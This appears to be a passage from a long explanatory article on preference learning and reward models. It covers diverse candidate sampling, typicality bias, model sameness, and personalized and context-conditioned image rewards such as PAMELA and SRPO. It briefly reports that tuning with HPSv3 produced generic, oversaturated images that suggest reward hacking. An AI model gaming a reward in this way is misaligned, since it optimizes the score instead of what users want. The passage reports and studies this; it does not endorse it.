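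The 96% in this example is close to what the researchers measured. Averaged over the 21 models, a set of four independent answers included a traditional answer for only 15% of prompts and a survival answer for 30%. If all prompts were alike, 15% would mean that about 4% of answers were traditional, and a rater would need to read 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, didn't reliably help, and it changed the wording more than the values.

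### Asking for answers that differ

The researchers' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It takes four steps:

1. The developer gives one model the user's prompt and asks for four answers in a single reply, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."
2. The model writes the answers one after another. When it writes the second, the first is already part of its input, so it can take a different position.
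3. Software splits the reply into four separate answers and shows them to a rater.
4. The rater picks one, and training proceeds as usual.

The instruction doesn't name any particular value, but the share of prompts with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

To test whether this helps training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset about values, and prepared three sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o played a rater who always wanted one particular value. The researchers trained Llama models on its choices, then had GPT-4o judge how often the trained model expressed that value more strongly than the original. A result of 50% means the model learned nothing. These results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was trained first to imitate the chosen answers and then directly on the choices, using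 the method of Rafailov and colleagues.

| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Drawing answers from 21 models helped much less than asking one model for answers that differ. Even the values that models already favour became easier to learn, because a model learns little about secularism, for example, from a choice between two equally secular answers. The third set of answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model size tested.

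However, GPT-4o, not people, supplied both the choices and the grades in these tests, and it applied a single value far more consistently than a person would. The results show that the new candidates make a preference learnable, but the tests didn't check whether religious users would like the resulting answers. A model's version of a traditional answer could easily be a caricature.

People did make the choices in Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes the dataset more useful for learning individual preferences. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how opinions split. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing, where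 they could mention things that none of the answers offered.

The annotators were less representative than the people in the survey. They had to know some English, 69% of those in India were men, and people over 55 often struggled with the software. The researchers built smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance them by education.

### A liking for familiar text

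Varied candidates don't guarantee varied outputs, because raters may all lean towards the same kind of answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that feels familiar, which they call typicality bias. They write the learned reward as

r(x, y) = true quality + α × log π_ref(y | x) + noise

where π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model, a language model without preference training, gives to answer y. If α is above zero, predictable text earns extra reward.

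To test this, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, then checked whether raters found the more predictable answer more helpful. Raters did tend to, with an estimated α of 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another's. But answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in quality. The more predictable one may also be clearer, which is a good reason to find it more helpful.

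Putting this reward into the fine-tuning formula from earlier gives

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model is asked for metaphors about time. It writes about a river in 60% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 10%, and people think all three are equally good. Without typicality bias, fine-tuning doesn't change those shares. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. At γ = 5, the river's share is 97%. A slight preference for the familiar therefore decides the outcome when the answers are otherwise equally good. The estimate of 0.57 can't go straight into this formula, because the researchers fitted it to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

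If nearly all raters share this bias, a separate reward model for each person would learn it too, as with attractive faces. Raters who judge one answer at a time may not even be making a mistake, because someone who enjoys a chatbot's familiar joke about coffee can't know that everyone gets the same one.

Much of the variety also survives inside the trained model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models should have picked evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one, even though the models could describe the right distribution. Verbalized Sampling uses this ability by asking the model for, say, five answers along with their probabilities. In creative writing, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompting and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.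 So a chat user who knows to ask differently can get back some of what training suppressed.

### Where the variety goes

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues linked preference training to less diverse output in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Zhang, Yu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence of mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers.

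Newer studies give mixed evidence about which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers, preserved diversity, and training directly on preferences then reduced it. But according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the stage that reduces diversity most differs between model families, and in some it is supervised fine-tuning. Some models even give answers more varied than the target they should match.

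Chatbots' answers can also be similar for reasons unrelated to ratings. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the fixed template marking whose turn it is in a chat narrows a model's answers, even at high temperature. *Character-Name Concentration* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in AI fiction, a lighthouse and a character named Elias, to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data. Pooled ratings are therefore one of several causes of sameness, and a chatbot's narrow range of answers isn't enough to show that its raters agreed.

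### Similar answers from different models

Sameness matters more if users can't avoid it by switching chatbots. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot. They chose 100 and sampled 50 answers to each from every model they tested, reporting 25 models in detail. They converted the answers to embeddings and measured how similar these were, with 1 meaning identical.

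The average similarity between a single model's answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Alibaba models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Those similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline for ordinary variety. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated questions as a reference, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question will be much closer than that. They measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32%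 of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is that models asked for a metaphor about time mostly choose a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the river appeared in 90% of the answers they obtained from the original study and weaving in only 3%, which is even more concentrated than an equal split between the two. There was also a long tail of rarer ideas. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most submissions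 came from language models.

They also reworded the request, for example by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Among answers they could classify, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase.

### How reward models score disputed answers

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can handle questions with many good answers. For each of 50 prompts, they had 25 people rate each of 15 answers, then had 25 people compare each of 10 pairs of answers. They checked how well the difference between the scores that each of six leading reward models gave two answers tracked the average human preference between them.

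Across all 500 pairs, the best reward model's scores correlated with people's preferences at 0.40, and the second best model's at 0.25. On the 325 pairs that divided people most, the correlations fell to 0.17 and 0.11.

Some drop is unavoidable because when people split evenly, their average preference is close to zero for every pair, so there is little to predict and chance plays a larger part. The result shows that reward models' scores are unreliable on disputed answers, but not that the models side with the majority. This matters because fine-tuning with a small β can turn even an accidental gap between two scores into a strong preference for one answer.

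The next round of ratings would then contain few examples of the other answer. This is the same feedback loop as in the recommender, with the chatbot supplying the answers to be rated.

### When sameness is what people want

Varied answers aren't useful when a question has one correct answer, such as the boiling point of water. About a quarter of the queries that Jiang and colleagues sorted were closed-ended. Some measures of collapse don't separate closed-ended questions from open-ended ones. In Liu's study, for example, 40–79% of questions in a test called TruthfulQA produced answers with a single meaning after preference training. TruthfulQA checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a developer should want a single meaning, provided it is the true one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that their method made creative writing more varied without reducing factual accuracy.

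For creative requests, how much sameness matters depends on who sees the results. A teacher with thirty similar essays to mark will care, as will someone who asked for ten ideas and got variations of one. A parent who needs one bedtime story may not care that other parents got a similar one.

Questions about values are different because people need an answer that suits them, or at least a choice. If a chatbot chose at random between spiritual and secular comfort, it would upset some grieving people who wanted the other kind. Negatively correlated sampling varies the answers that raters compare. How the chatbot later answers a particular user is a separate decision, so it doesn't have to be random.

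Many requests also mix facts with values. A parent asking about a vaccine might want an answer that respects their faith, but every version should list the same side effects. Developers also don't have to satisfy every preference the data reveal. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of survival values that includes low tolerance and distrust of outsiders, and they don't recommend releasing models tuned only to one of these values.

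### Guessing what a group would prefer

A chatbot might avoid some of these problems if it could work out what a user's community thinks. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested this ability with 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. A model received a profile of a community, one of its posts, and about four replies to that post, and had to pick the reply that the community liked best.

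The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. GPT-4o was right 39% of the time and Grok-4 37%. Models did even worse at ranking all the replies by popularity, where the best score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 (no agreement with the true order) to 1 (a perfect match). Accuracy was also lower for small communities, which are the most likely to be outvoted when ratings are pooled.

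The best models now available are much stronger than these and may do better. The test is also harder than it sounds, because a reply on Reddit can win votes by being early or funny. Lin and Wei don't report how well a community's own members would do. Upvotes are pooled ratings too, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict what most of a community prefers, not what each member prefers.

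More detail about the community helped. Models did better with its raw conversations than with a summary, and better with a summary than with basic facts about the forum. Lin and Wei also trained a small model on the communities' preferences and used it to predict individuals' survey answers, treating each person as a mixture of the groups they belong to. This method predicted the answers better than describing the person in a prompt did.

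## Personalized reward models for images

A personalized reward model takes the prompt, the image and information about the viewer as input. It can therefore rank the same two images in opposite orders for two people, which a pooled reward model cannot do. This helps only if the differences between people's tastes are stable over time.

### Telling private taste from noise

Psychologists separate lasting taste from noise by having people rate the same images twice and treating any change in a person's ratings as noise.

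Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used this method with 95 women, mostly psychology students. The women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 photographs of men's faces, then rated them all again a week later. About half were told to follow their own taste, and their ratings varied for these reasons:

| Source of variation | Abstract art | Faces |
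|---|---|---|
| Some images appeal more to everyone (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Some images appeal more to a particular person (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Some people give higher ratings to everything | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Inconsistency and other noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

The third row doesn't matter to a reward model trained on choices, because a generous rater still picks the same picture from a pair. Without it, the private share of taste is

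private / (private + shared)

which comes to 74% for abstract art and 36% for faces. Leder and colleagues took this measure from Johannes Hönekopp, who found in 2006 that private and shared taste contributed about equally to ratings of faces. The result depends on how varied the faces are, as *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* points out. Adding a few faces that nobody likes would raise the shared part without changing anyone's taste.

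The table also gives a rough limit on how well any reward model could do. A perfect pooled model could account for about 19% of the variation in one woman's ratings of abstract art, and a perfect personal model for about 73%. For faces, the figures are 50% and 79%.

Averages can hide individual disagreement, so a developer who checked only average ratings could conclude that people agreed. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports beauty ratings of pictures from OASIS, a standard image set. The average ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.976, but ratings from pairs of individuals correlated at only 0.40 on average.

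Agreement also depends on the subject of the picture. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) measured agreement by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. The correlations were 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.4 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks, as reported in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* (Isik and Vessel, 2019). People repeated their own ratings about equally well for every kind of image, so noise doesn't explain the low agreement on art.

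*Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018) reports that people also agreed most about faces and landscapes when they had to press keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen. It also says that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite. That claim is too strong, because it would require a negative correlation.

Instructions to raters can suppress some private taste before anyone pools the ratings. When Leder and colleagues asked the other half of their participants to guess what people in general would like, the private share fell from 74% to 68% for abstract art and from 36% to 27% for faces. The request for "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" in HPS v2's instructions may have had a similar, modest effect.

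### How PAMELA predicts one person's rating

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe et al., 2026) introduces PAMELA, a dataset and reward model intended to capture individual taste in generated images. The dataset has about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. About two-fifths of the images imitate art, and the rest look like photographs. About 200 people rated images on a slider from "bad" to "excellent" for how beautiful they found them and how much they liked them. Fifteen people rated each image, so disagreements between individuals are easy to see.

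The reward model has five inputs: the image, the prompt, a description of the image's content and style, a description of the rater (such as age, gender and experience of art), and a list of numbers specific to that rater. A small neural network combines them to predict the rating. Training adjusts the rater's numbers along with the network, so these numbers can capture tastes that the description of the rater doesn't include. Maerten and colleagues also trained on LAPIS, with about 12,000 artworks, and PARA, with about 30,000 photographs. Both datasets have roughly 25 ratings per image.

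A new user has no such numbers, so the researchers estimate them from those of similar people:

1. The new user rates 15 images.
2. Software converts each image into an embedding v and averages the embeddings, weighting each by its rating r, to get a profile:

   profile = (r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + … + r₁₅v₁₅) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₅)

3. It finds the five people in the training data with the most similar profiles.
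4. It averages those five people's numbers, with weights proportional to exp(similarity/0.1). Someone with a similarity of 0.9 therefore counts 2.7 times as much as someone with 0.8.

This method has two weaknesses. The profile depends on which images a person happened to see as well as which they liked, so two people with identical tastes could get different profiles. An average of five other people also can't represent a taste unlike any of theirs.

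### How much the personal information helps

Maerten and colleagues tested their reward model, PAMELA, on 27 new users. They measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the higher score to the image the user rated higher. PAMELA reached 66.3%, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, 59.8% for ImageReward and 51.1% for the LAION predictor.

Even PAMELA's small lead over HPSv3 may not come from the 15 ratings. In another test, removing the rater-specific numbers raised accuracy for new users from 70.6% to 71.9%, averaged over PAMELA, LAPIS and PARA. It lowered accuracy for people in the training data from 73.1% to 71.2%. The numbers helped when they were fitted to a person's own ratings during training, but slightly reduced accuracy when they were estimated from 15 images.

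The researchers tried several sample sizes on the test data, and 15 gave the highest accuracy. With 5 or 10 rated images, accuracy was between 63.7% and 64.7%, about the same as HPSv3's. With 20 or 25, it was about 65%. There is no obvious reason for 25 ratings to work worse than 15, so the peak may be partly luck.

Pairs on which people disagreed are a better test of personalization. If one person prefers A and another prefers B, a single score can match only one of them, so a pooled model gets 50%. PAMELA got 61.4% for known users and 55.2% for new ones. A model would get the same results by predicting 23% of the disputed pairs correctly for known users, or 10% for new ones, and guessing on the rest. The reward model picks up some individual taste, though for new users part of the improvement over 50% may come from the demographic description.

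Even a perfect model wouldn't reach 100% accuracy, because some disagreements are near-ties that a small move of the slider would reverse. When the researchers left out pairs with similar ratings, PAMELA's overall accuracy rose to nearly 80%, but its lead over HPSv3 grew only slightly. They collected only one rating per person for each image, so they can't separate private taste from inconsistency the way Leder and colleagues could. Asking some people to rate the same images again would show how much models could still improve.

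### Images tuned to the viewer, and to someone else

To make images for a particular person, Maerten and colleagues had a language model write 20 variations of a prompt, generated an image from each with FLUX.2-dev, and kept the variation with the highest reward. They did this for up to five rounds, with 18 prompts, for six people from the training data. The six people then made 7,650 comparisons without knowing how the researchers had produced each image.

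| Image | Elo score | Expected win rate against the HPSv3-tuned image |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer with PAMELA | 1065 | 65% |
| Tuned to someone else with PAMELA | 1038 | 61% |
| Not tuned | 1016 | 58% |
| Tuned with HPSv3 | 959 | 50% |
| Tuned with Q-Align, another pooled model | 922 | 45% |

Images tuned to the viewer finished 106 points ahead of those tuned with HPSv3, and images tuned to someone else finished 79 points ahead. Only 27 points of the gain therefore came from using the viewer's own profile, which means that people would choose the image tuned to them over one tuned to somebody else about 54% of the time.

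Newer and better-matched training data could explain much of the remaining gain. PAMELA was trained on images from Flux 2 and Nano Banana, and the study used a version of Flux 2. HPSv3 was trained on older images, many of them filtered for agreement. Tuning with HPSv3 made the images less popular than not tuning at all. Maerten and colleagues describe these images as generic and oversaturated, which suggests reward hacking.

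A fairer comparison would use a pooled model trained on PAMELA's own ratings. That model might beat a profile tuned to someone else, since the profile includes the other person's quirks, and personalization would then add less than 27 points. The test also covered only six people and 18 prompts, so it is unclear how well the result would hold for other users.

### Reasoning from past choices and learning personal weights

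*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) uses written reasoning instead of a list of numbers. Its reward model, PIGReward, has two parts, both based on a model that handles images and text. The first writes an explanation of each of a person's past choices. The second uses those explanations to pick criteria that seem to matter to that person, scores two new images on each criterion and adds up the scores. The criteria might include realism for one user and imaginative storytelling for another. PIGReward can adapt to a new user from a few past choices, without extra training.

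*Personalize at Test Time*, a paper from October 2026, instead gives each person a set of weights. A shared model scores every image on 50 visual dimensions, which condense about 500 attributes such as art style, palette and mood. *Personalize at Test Time* then defines person u's reward as

r_u = λ_u1 × s₁ + λ_u2 × s₂ + … + λ_u50 × s₅₀

The s's are the image's 50 scores, which are the same for everyone, and the λ's are that person's weights. People who like grain and people who like gloss could have opposite weights on the scores related to texture. Each person's weights are fitted to their own choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. Each weight is the sum of a shared value and a personal deviation, with a penalty on large deviations. The reward for someone who has made few choices is therefore close to the pooled one, and it becomes more personal as they make more choices.

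In a preliminary test, the researchers applied the weights directly to existing scores: CLIP, the LAION predictor, HPS v2, PickScore and a measure of colourfulness. After 100 choices, the fitted weights predicted about 90% of new ones, while the best single score predicted 77–82%. But the five users were simulated and their choices followed a weighted sum by design, so the test shows that the fitting works without showing that real people's tastes follow one.

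The next table compares predictions of real people's choices with and without personal information.

| Reward model and test | Without personal information | With personal information |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA, disputed pairs, known users | 50% | 61.4% |
| PIGReward, its own benchmark | 67.9% | 84.9% |
| PIGReward, Pick-a-Pic | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| 50 personal weights, Pick-a-Pic | 69.5% | 77.1% |

PIGReward scored 84.9% on an unusually favourable test. In the benchmark, 75 users ranked sets of four images made from different elaborations of one short prompt, and Lee and colleagues removed sets that seemed unlikely to divide people. Nearly all their published percentages are multiples of 1/106, so the test probably had only about 106 comparisons. The gain over the best model without personal information is still too large to be chance, which suggests that a model can learn a lot about someone's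 taste from a few past choices when the options differ sharply.

PIGReward scored much lower on Pick-a-Pic, where the options were often more alike. Given the same history, the underlying model scored 61.5% without PIGReward's special training, so that training added only about 2 points. The pooled models also look suspiciously weak in this test. PickScore got 51%, close to chance, although it did much better than chance in Kirstain and colleagues' own test.

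The 50 personal weights give the clearest evidence that personalization itself helps, because both figures in that row come from the same users and training data. The test covered 631 of Pick-a-Pic's most active users and held back 50 choices from each. Personal weights improved accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 points, even in the group with only 11 to 20 choices to learn from.

Some of that gain could reflect context instead of lasting taste. The Pick-a-Pic app kept the winning image on the screen and paired it with a new one, so the same image can appear in several of a user's pairs. Unless the researchers kept all the pairs from one prompt together when they split the data, the weights could have been fitted to what someone wanted in one session and then tested on choices from that same session.

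It is less certain that users would like the resulting images, because the judge was GPT-5.5, working from a profile it had written after seeing ten of each person's choices. Using the person's weights to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced images that GPT-5.5 preferred to the ordinary ones in 63.0% of comparisons. Adding a written description of the person's taste to the prompt achieved 55.7%. General quality scores such as PickScore's hardly changed, so the personalized images probably weren't just more polished.

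Lee and colleagues did test PIGReward with real users, the annotators who had supplied the past choices. These annotators preferred images from prompts tuned with PIGReward to images from the original prompts and from prompts rewritten by a general-purpose optimizer. But neither study compared images tuned to the viewer with images tuned to someone else, which was the most informative comparison in the PAMELA study.

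### Midjourney's personal profiles

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, has offered personalization since 2024. Users compare pairs of images on its website and then add "--p" to a prompt to apply their profile. At first they needed at least 200 ratings or likes, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. Users can set the profile's strength from 0 (off) to 1,000, with 100 as the default. They can also apply someone else's profile by entering that person's code, as Midjourney's *Personalization* explains.

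Midjourney later made profiles quicker to build. It said users needed 40 ratings to start, and that a profile should be fairly stable by 200 and would still be improving at 2,000. Users could also keep several profiles, or build one from a "moodboard" of pictures they uploaded.

Personalization then became a standard part of the product. Midjourney turned it on by default in version 7, in April 2025, and required about 200 ratings to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Midjourney’s V7 debuts with personalization and improved image quality*. Users of version 8.1 also had to unlock a profile first, according to the *V8.1 Community Release Notes*. Midjourney's *Version 8.2*, announcing the July 2026 release, promises a much better understanding of users' taste, especially for people with many ratings, and a larger pool of images to rate. Version 7 profiles still work in version 8.2,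 according to Midjourney's *Using the Website*.

The announcements give no accuracy figures, so they don't show how well the profiles work. The documentation covers how to use a profile but not how it changes the image, so Midjourney may not use a personalized reward model at all. The product does show that a large service can collect hundreds of ratings from individual users and offer each of them a different default look.

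### What personalization costs

At five seconds per comparison, 200 ratings take about 17 minutes, which a professional may accept but a casual user may not. More ratings may not be worth the time. Gwern, a writer who rated many Midjourney images, got very little from ratings beyond about 400 and complained that many of the images were meaningless or malformed. People with unusual tastes probably have to give the most ratings, because new users in *Personalize at Test Time* start near the pooled taste, which already suits people with common preferences.

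A developer could avoid this effort by learning from ordinary use, such as which images people download, but would then have to record more of what they do. *Personalize at Test Time* warns that users' histories and even their learned weights may reveal sensitive information. A person's choices among faces might show whom they find attractive. Privacy also slows research. *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (Abdal, 2026) cites privacy as the reason real user data is inaccessible, and many researchers test their methods on invented people instead.

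Demographic information seems to add little. Removing it lowered PAMELA's average accuracy for new users across the three datasets only from 70.6% to 70.3%. Yet it can visibly change the images. When Maerten and colleagues tuned images to age groups instead of individuals, those for younger people had more saturated colours. This may reflect an average difference between the groups, but a 25-year-old who likes muted colours would get images too saturated for their taste because of their age. Medical News Today describes a study led by Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer in which even identical twins could differ sharply in the faces they found attractive. Twins share an age and usually a background, so demographic information could not distinguish them.

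A profile can also limit people to their past taste. If a generator mostly shows someone images that fit their profile, their later ratings will cover a narrower range. Similar feedback loops in recommender systems make users more alike despite personalization. Taste in one kind of picture also may not carry over to another. In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, people ranked paintings and photographs with matching content. On a scale from 0 (the greatest possible difference) to 4 (identical rankings), the average consistency was about 2 for landscapes and 1.6 for portraits. A profile built from photographs could therefore lead a generator to make paintings that the person doesn't like.

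A taste profile can also override the current request. One of Maerten and colleagues' prompts described raw concrete walls with hanging plants. Tuning for one user moved the scene to a misty forest, and tuning for another moved it to a city street. Each change appeared in two separate runs, which the researchers present as evidence that the reward model captures stable individual taste. But they had told the language model to keep the content of the prompt, and neither user had asked for a forest or a street. With a prompt for floating rocks "inspired by surrealist art", tuning made the picture more photorealistic. PAMELA's raters judged how much they liked an image, not how well it followed the prompt, so their ratings did little to train the reward model to penalize these changes.

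The same thing could happen in Midjourney if users rely heavily on their profiles. In *Midjourney V8 Prompting*, Crosley quotes the company's advice to "lean heavily into personalization" and argues that the profile has replaced the prompt as the main creative input. Relying on a profile could save someone with a consistent style a lot of typing. The designer from the earlier example, who makes horror posters and hotel advertisements, could turn down the profile's strength or keep a separate profile for each kind of work. With separate profiles, they would have to rate enough images for each and remember to switch between them.

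## Rewards conditioned on the request, a rubric or a declared style

A taste profile records what someone usually likes, which may not be what they need today. Developers can instead score each output against the current request, a written list of criteria or a named style, none of which requires a record of the user's past choices.

### Why seeing the prompt is not enough

PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS models already take the prompt as an input, but general appeal can still raise an image's score. Suppose a reward adds an image's appeal to its match with the prompt, and someone asks for "a rough pencil sketch of a lighthouse".

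| | Appeal | Match with prompt | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough sketch | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Glossy painting | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The prompt affects these scores. If the user had asked for a glossy painting and the two matches were swapped, the painting would lead by 7 points instead of 1. But the painting scores higher with either prompt, and a model fine-tuned with a small β would almost always produce it, even with a lead of 1.

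A single score lets easy gains in looks make up for missing content. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, an AI judge found that its images included less of what the prompt asked for than the untuned generator's did, and the gap widened as training went on. With the Arena reward model, the images stayed at least as attractive as before.

### Choosing a context, then judging within it

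Pitis and colleagues proposed splitting the prediction of preferences into two steps: work out the context, then judge the outputs within it. They showed that the total error cannot exceed the sum of two parts:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Δ is the true difference in value between two outputs, c is the true context, and a hat marks the model's estimate of either. For a horror poster, the designer values the grainy picture 6 points above the glossy one. Suppose a model estimates this difference as 5 when given the poster as context and −5 when given a hotel advertisement. If it correctly infers that the context is the poster, its error is 1 point. If it infers the hotel advertisement instead, its error is 11 points, 10 of which come from the wrong context.

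To test the second step, they had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples, arranged in pairs. In one pair, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context calls for nutritional facts and history, the other for the economic impact on the food industry. The better answer changes with the context, so a model that ignores the context gets 50%, however well it predicts general preferences. Some contexts are short criteria, and others are scenarios that describe why the person is asking. In a check of 100 examples, people agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

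The last column of the table comes from a different test. The researchers took real people's choices from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare chatbots, and added an instruction to rate poor answers higher. A model that follows this instruction should disagree with most of the original choices, so a lower score is better.

| Model | No context | Criterion given | Scenario given | Told to favour poor answers |
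|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% | 39% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 52% | 93% | 81% | 35% |
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51% | 87% | 75% | 65% |
| The same, tuned on the new data | 51% | 99% | 96% | 52% |

The tuned model did almost perfectly on the kind of data it had trained on, but much less well when instructed to favour poor answers. Its agreement with people's choices fell from 77% without any instruction to 52% with this one, whereas reversing every judgement would have brought it down to 23%. This suggests that training on ordinary changes of context doesn't fully teach a reward model to reverse its usual ranking, which it must also do for requests for deliberately unattractive images.

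Guessing the context may be the harder step. On the Chatbot Arena choices, adding a context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and the two answers raised the tuned model's accuracy only from 77% to 78%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had picked, accuracy was 91%. That figure overstates the possible gain, because a context written with knowledge of the choice can reveal it, but it gives a rough idea of how much a better guess could add.

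Pitis and colleagues deliberately made their examples easy to judge, and they warn that synthetic preferences may not match those of real users. Later work also conditions the reward on context but supplies that context differently. *RewardAnything* (2025) trains a model to score answers against any principle written in plain language. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) replaces the written principle with a few example choices that share a criterion. It also estimates a range for the probability that one answer is better, to indicate the model's uncertainty.

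Examples are convenient for someone who can't put a criterion into words, but models may not learn much from them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the examples shown to reward models, and few of the models' correct predictions changed. The models had evidently been relying on something other than the preferences in the examples. The paper proposes updating the model on the examples instead of only showing them to it.

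### Scoring one image under two descriptions

Another way to deal with general appeal is to subtract it. SRPO, short for Semantic Relative Preference Optimization, scores the same image twice, once with wanted words added to the prompt and once with unwanted words, and uses the difference as the reward. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, designed it for reward models built like CLIP, which multiply an image embedding v by a text embedding t. The new reward is

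r = v · t₁ − v · t₂ = v · (t₁ − t₂)

where t₁ comes from the prompt with the wanted words and t₂ from the prompt with the unwanted ones. Suppose a reward model adds 4 points to any glossy image, whatever the prompt. The other points in these invented scores come from how well the image matches the words.

| Image of an old house | Scored as "realistic photo" | Scored as "CG render" | Difference |
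|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photo | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Glossy photo | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 |
| Glossy render | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | −2 |

With ordinary scoring, the glossy render beats the plain photo by 5 to 3, although the prompt asks for a realistic photo. In the last column, the 4 points for gloss cancel out, so the plain photo beats the render and ties with the glossy photo. Unlike the attractiveness correction, this method doesn't require anyone to name and measure the bias first. That is useful because reward models have odd biases. According to Shen, Li and colleagues, HPS v2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed areas.

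The bonus cancels exactly only if it is the same under both descriptions. If gloss added 4 points under "realistic photo" but 6 under "CG render", the glossy photo's difference would fall to 0, and training would discourage gloss instead of ignoring it. Subtraction also removes preferences that a user would want to keep if they apply equally under both descriptions. If a malformed hand lowers both scores by 3 points, the difference no longer penalizes it.

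Shen, Li and colleagues also give a milder version:

r = k × (score with wanted words) + (1 − k) × (score with unwanted words)

The two weights add up to 1, so a constant bonus or penalty keeps its original size, while a k above 1 magnifies the difference between the scores under the two descriptions. At k = 3, the plain photo scores 7, the glossy photo 11 and the render 1. Both photos now outscore the render because they match the requested style, and the glossy photo outscores the plain one because it has more general appeal.

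The main test used FLUX.1-dev, tuned with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Ten trained annotators and three experts judged images from 500 prompts, with five people on each. The table gives the percentage of images they rated "excellent".

| Training | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| DanceGRPO, an earlier method | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align, SRPO's training method with the ordinary score | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
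| SRPO | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

All the tuned versions used the same reward model, so the gain came from how the developers used the score. SRPO's images averaged 0.289 on HPSv2.1, no higher than before training, while Direct-Align raised the average to 0.294 but lowered people's ratings. This is good evidence that a reward model contains useful information that its plain score hides.

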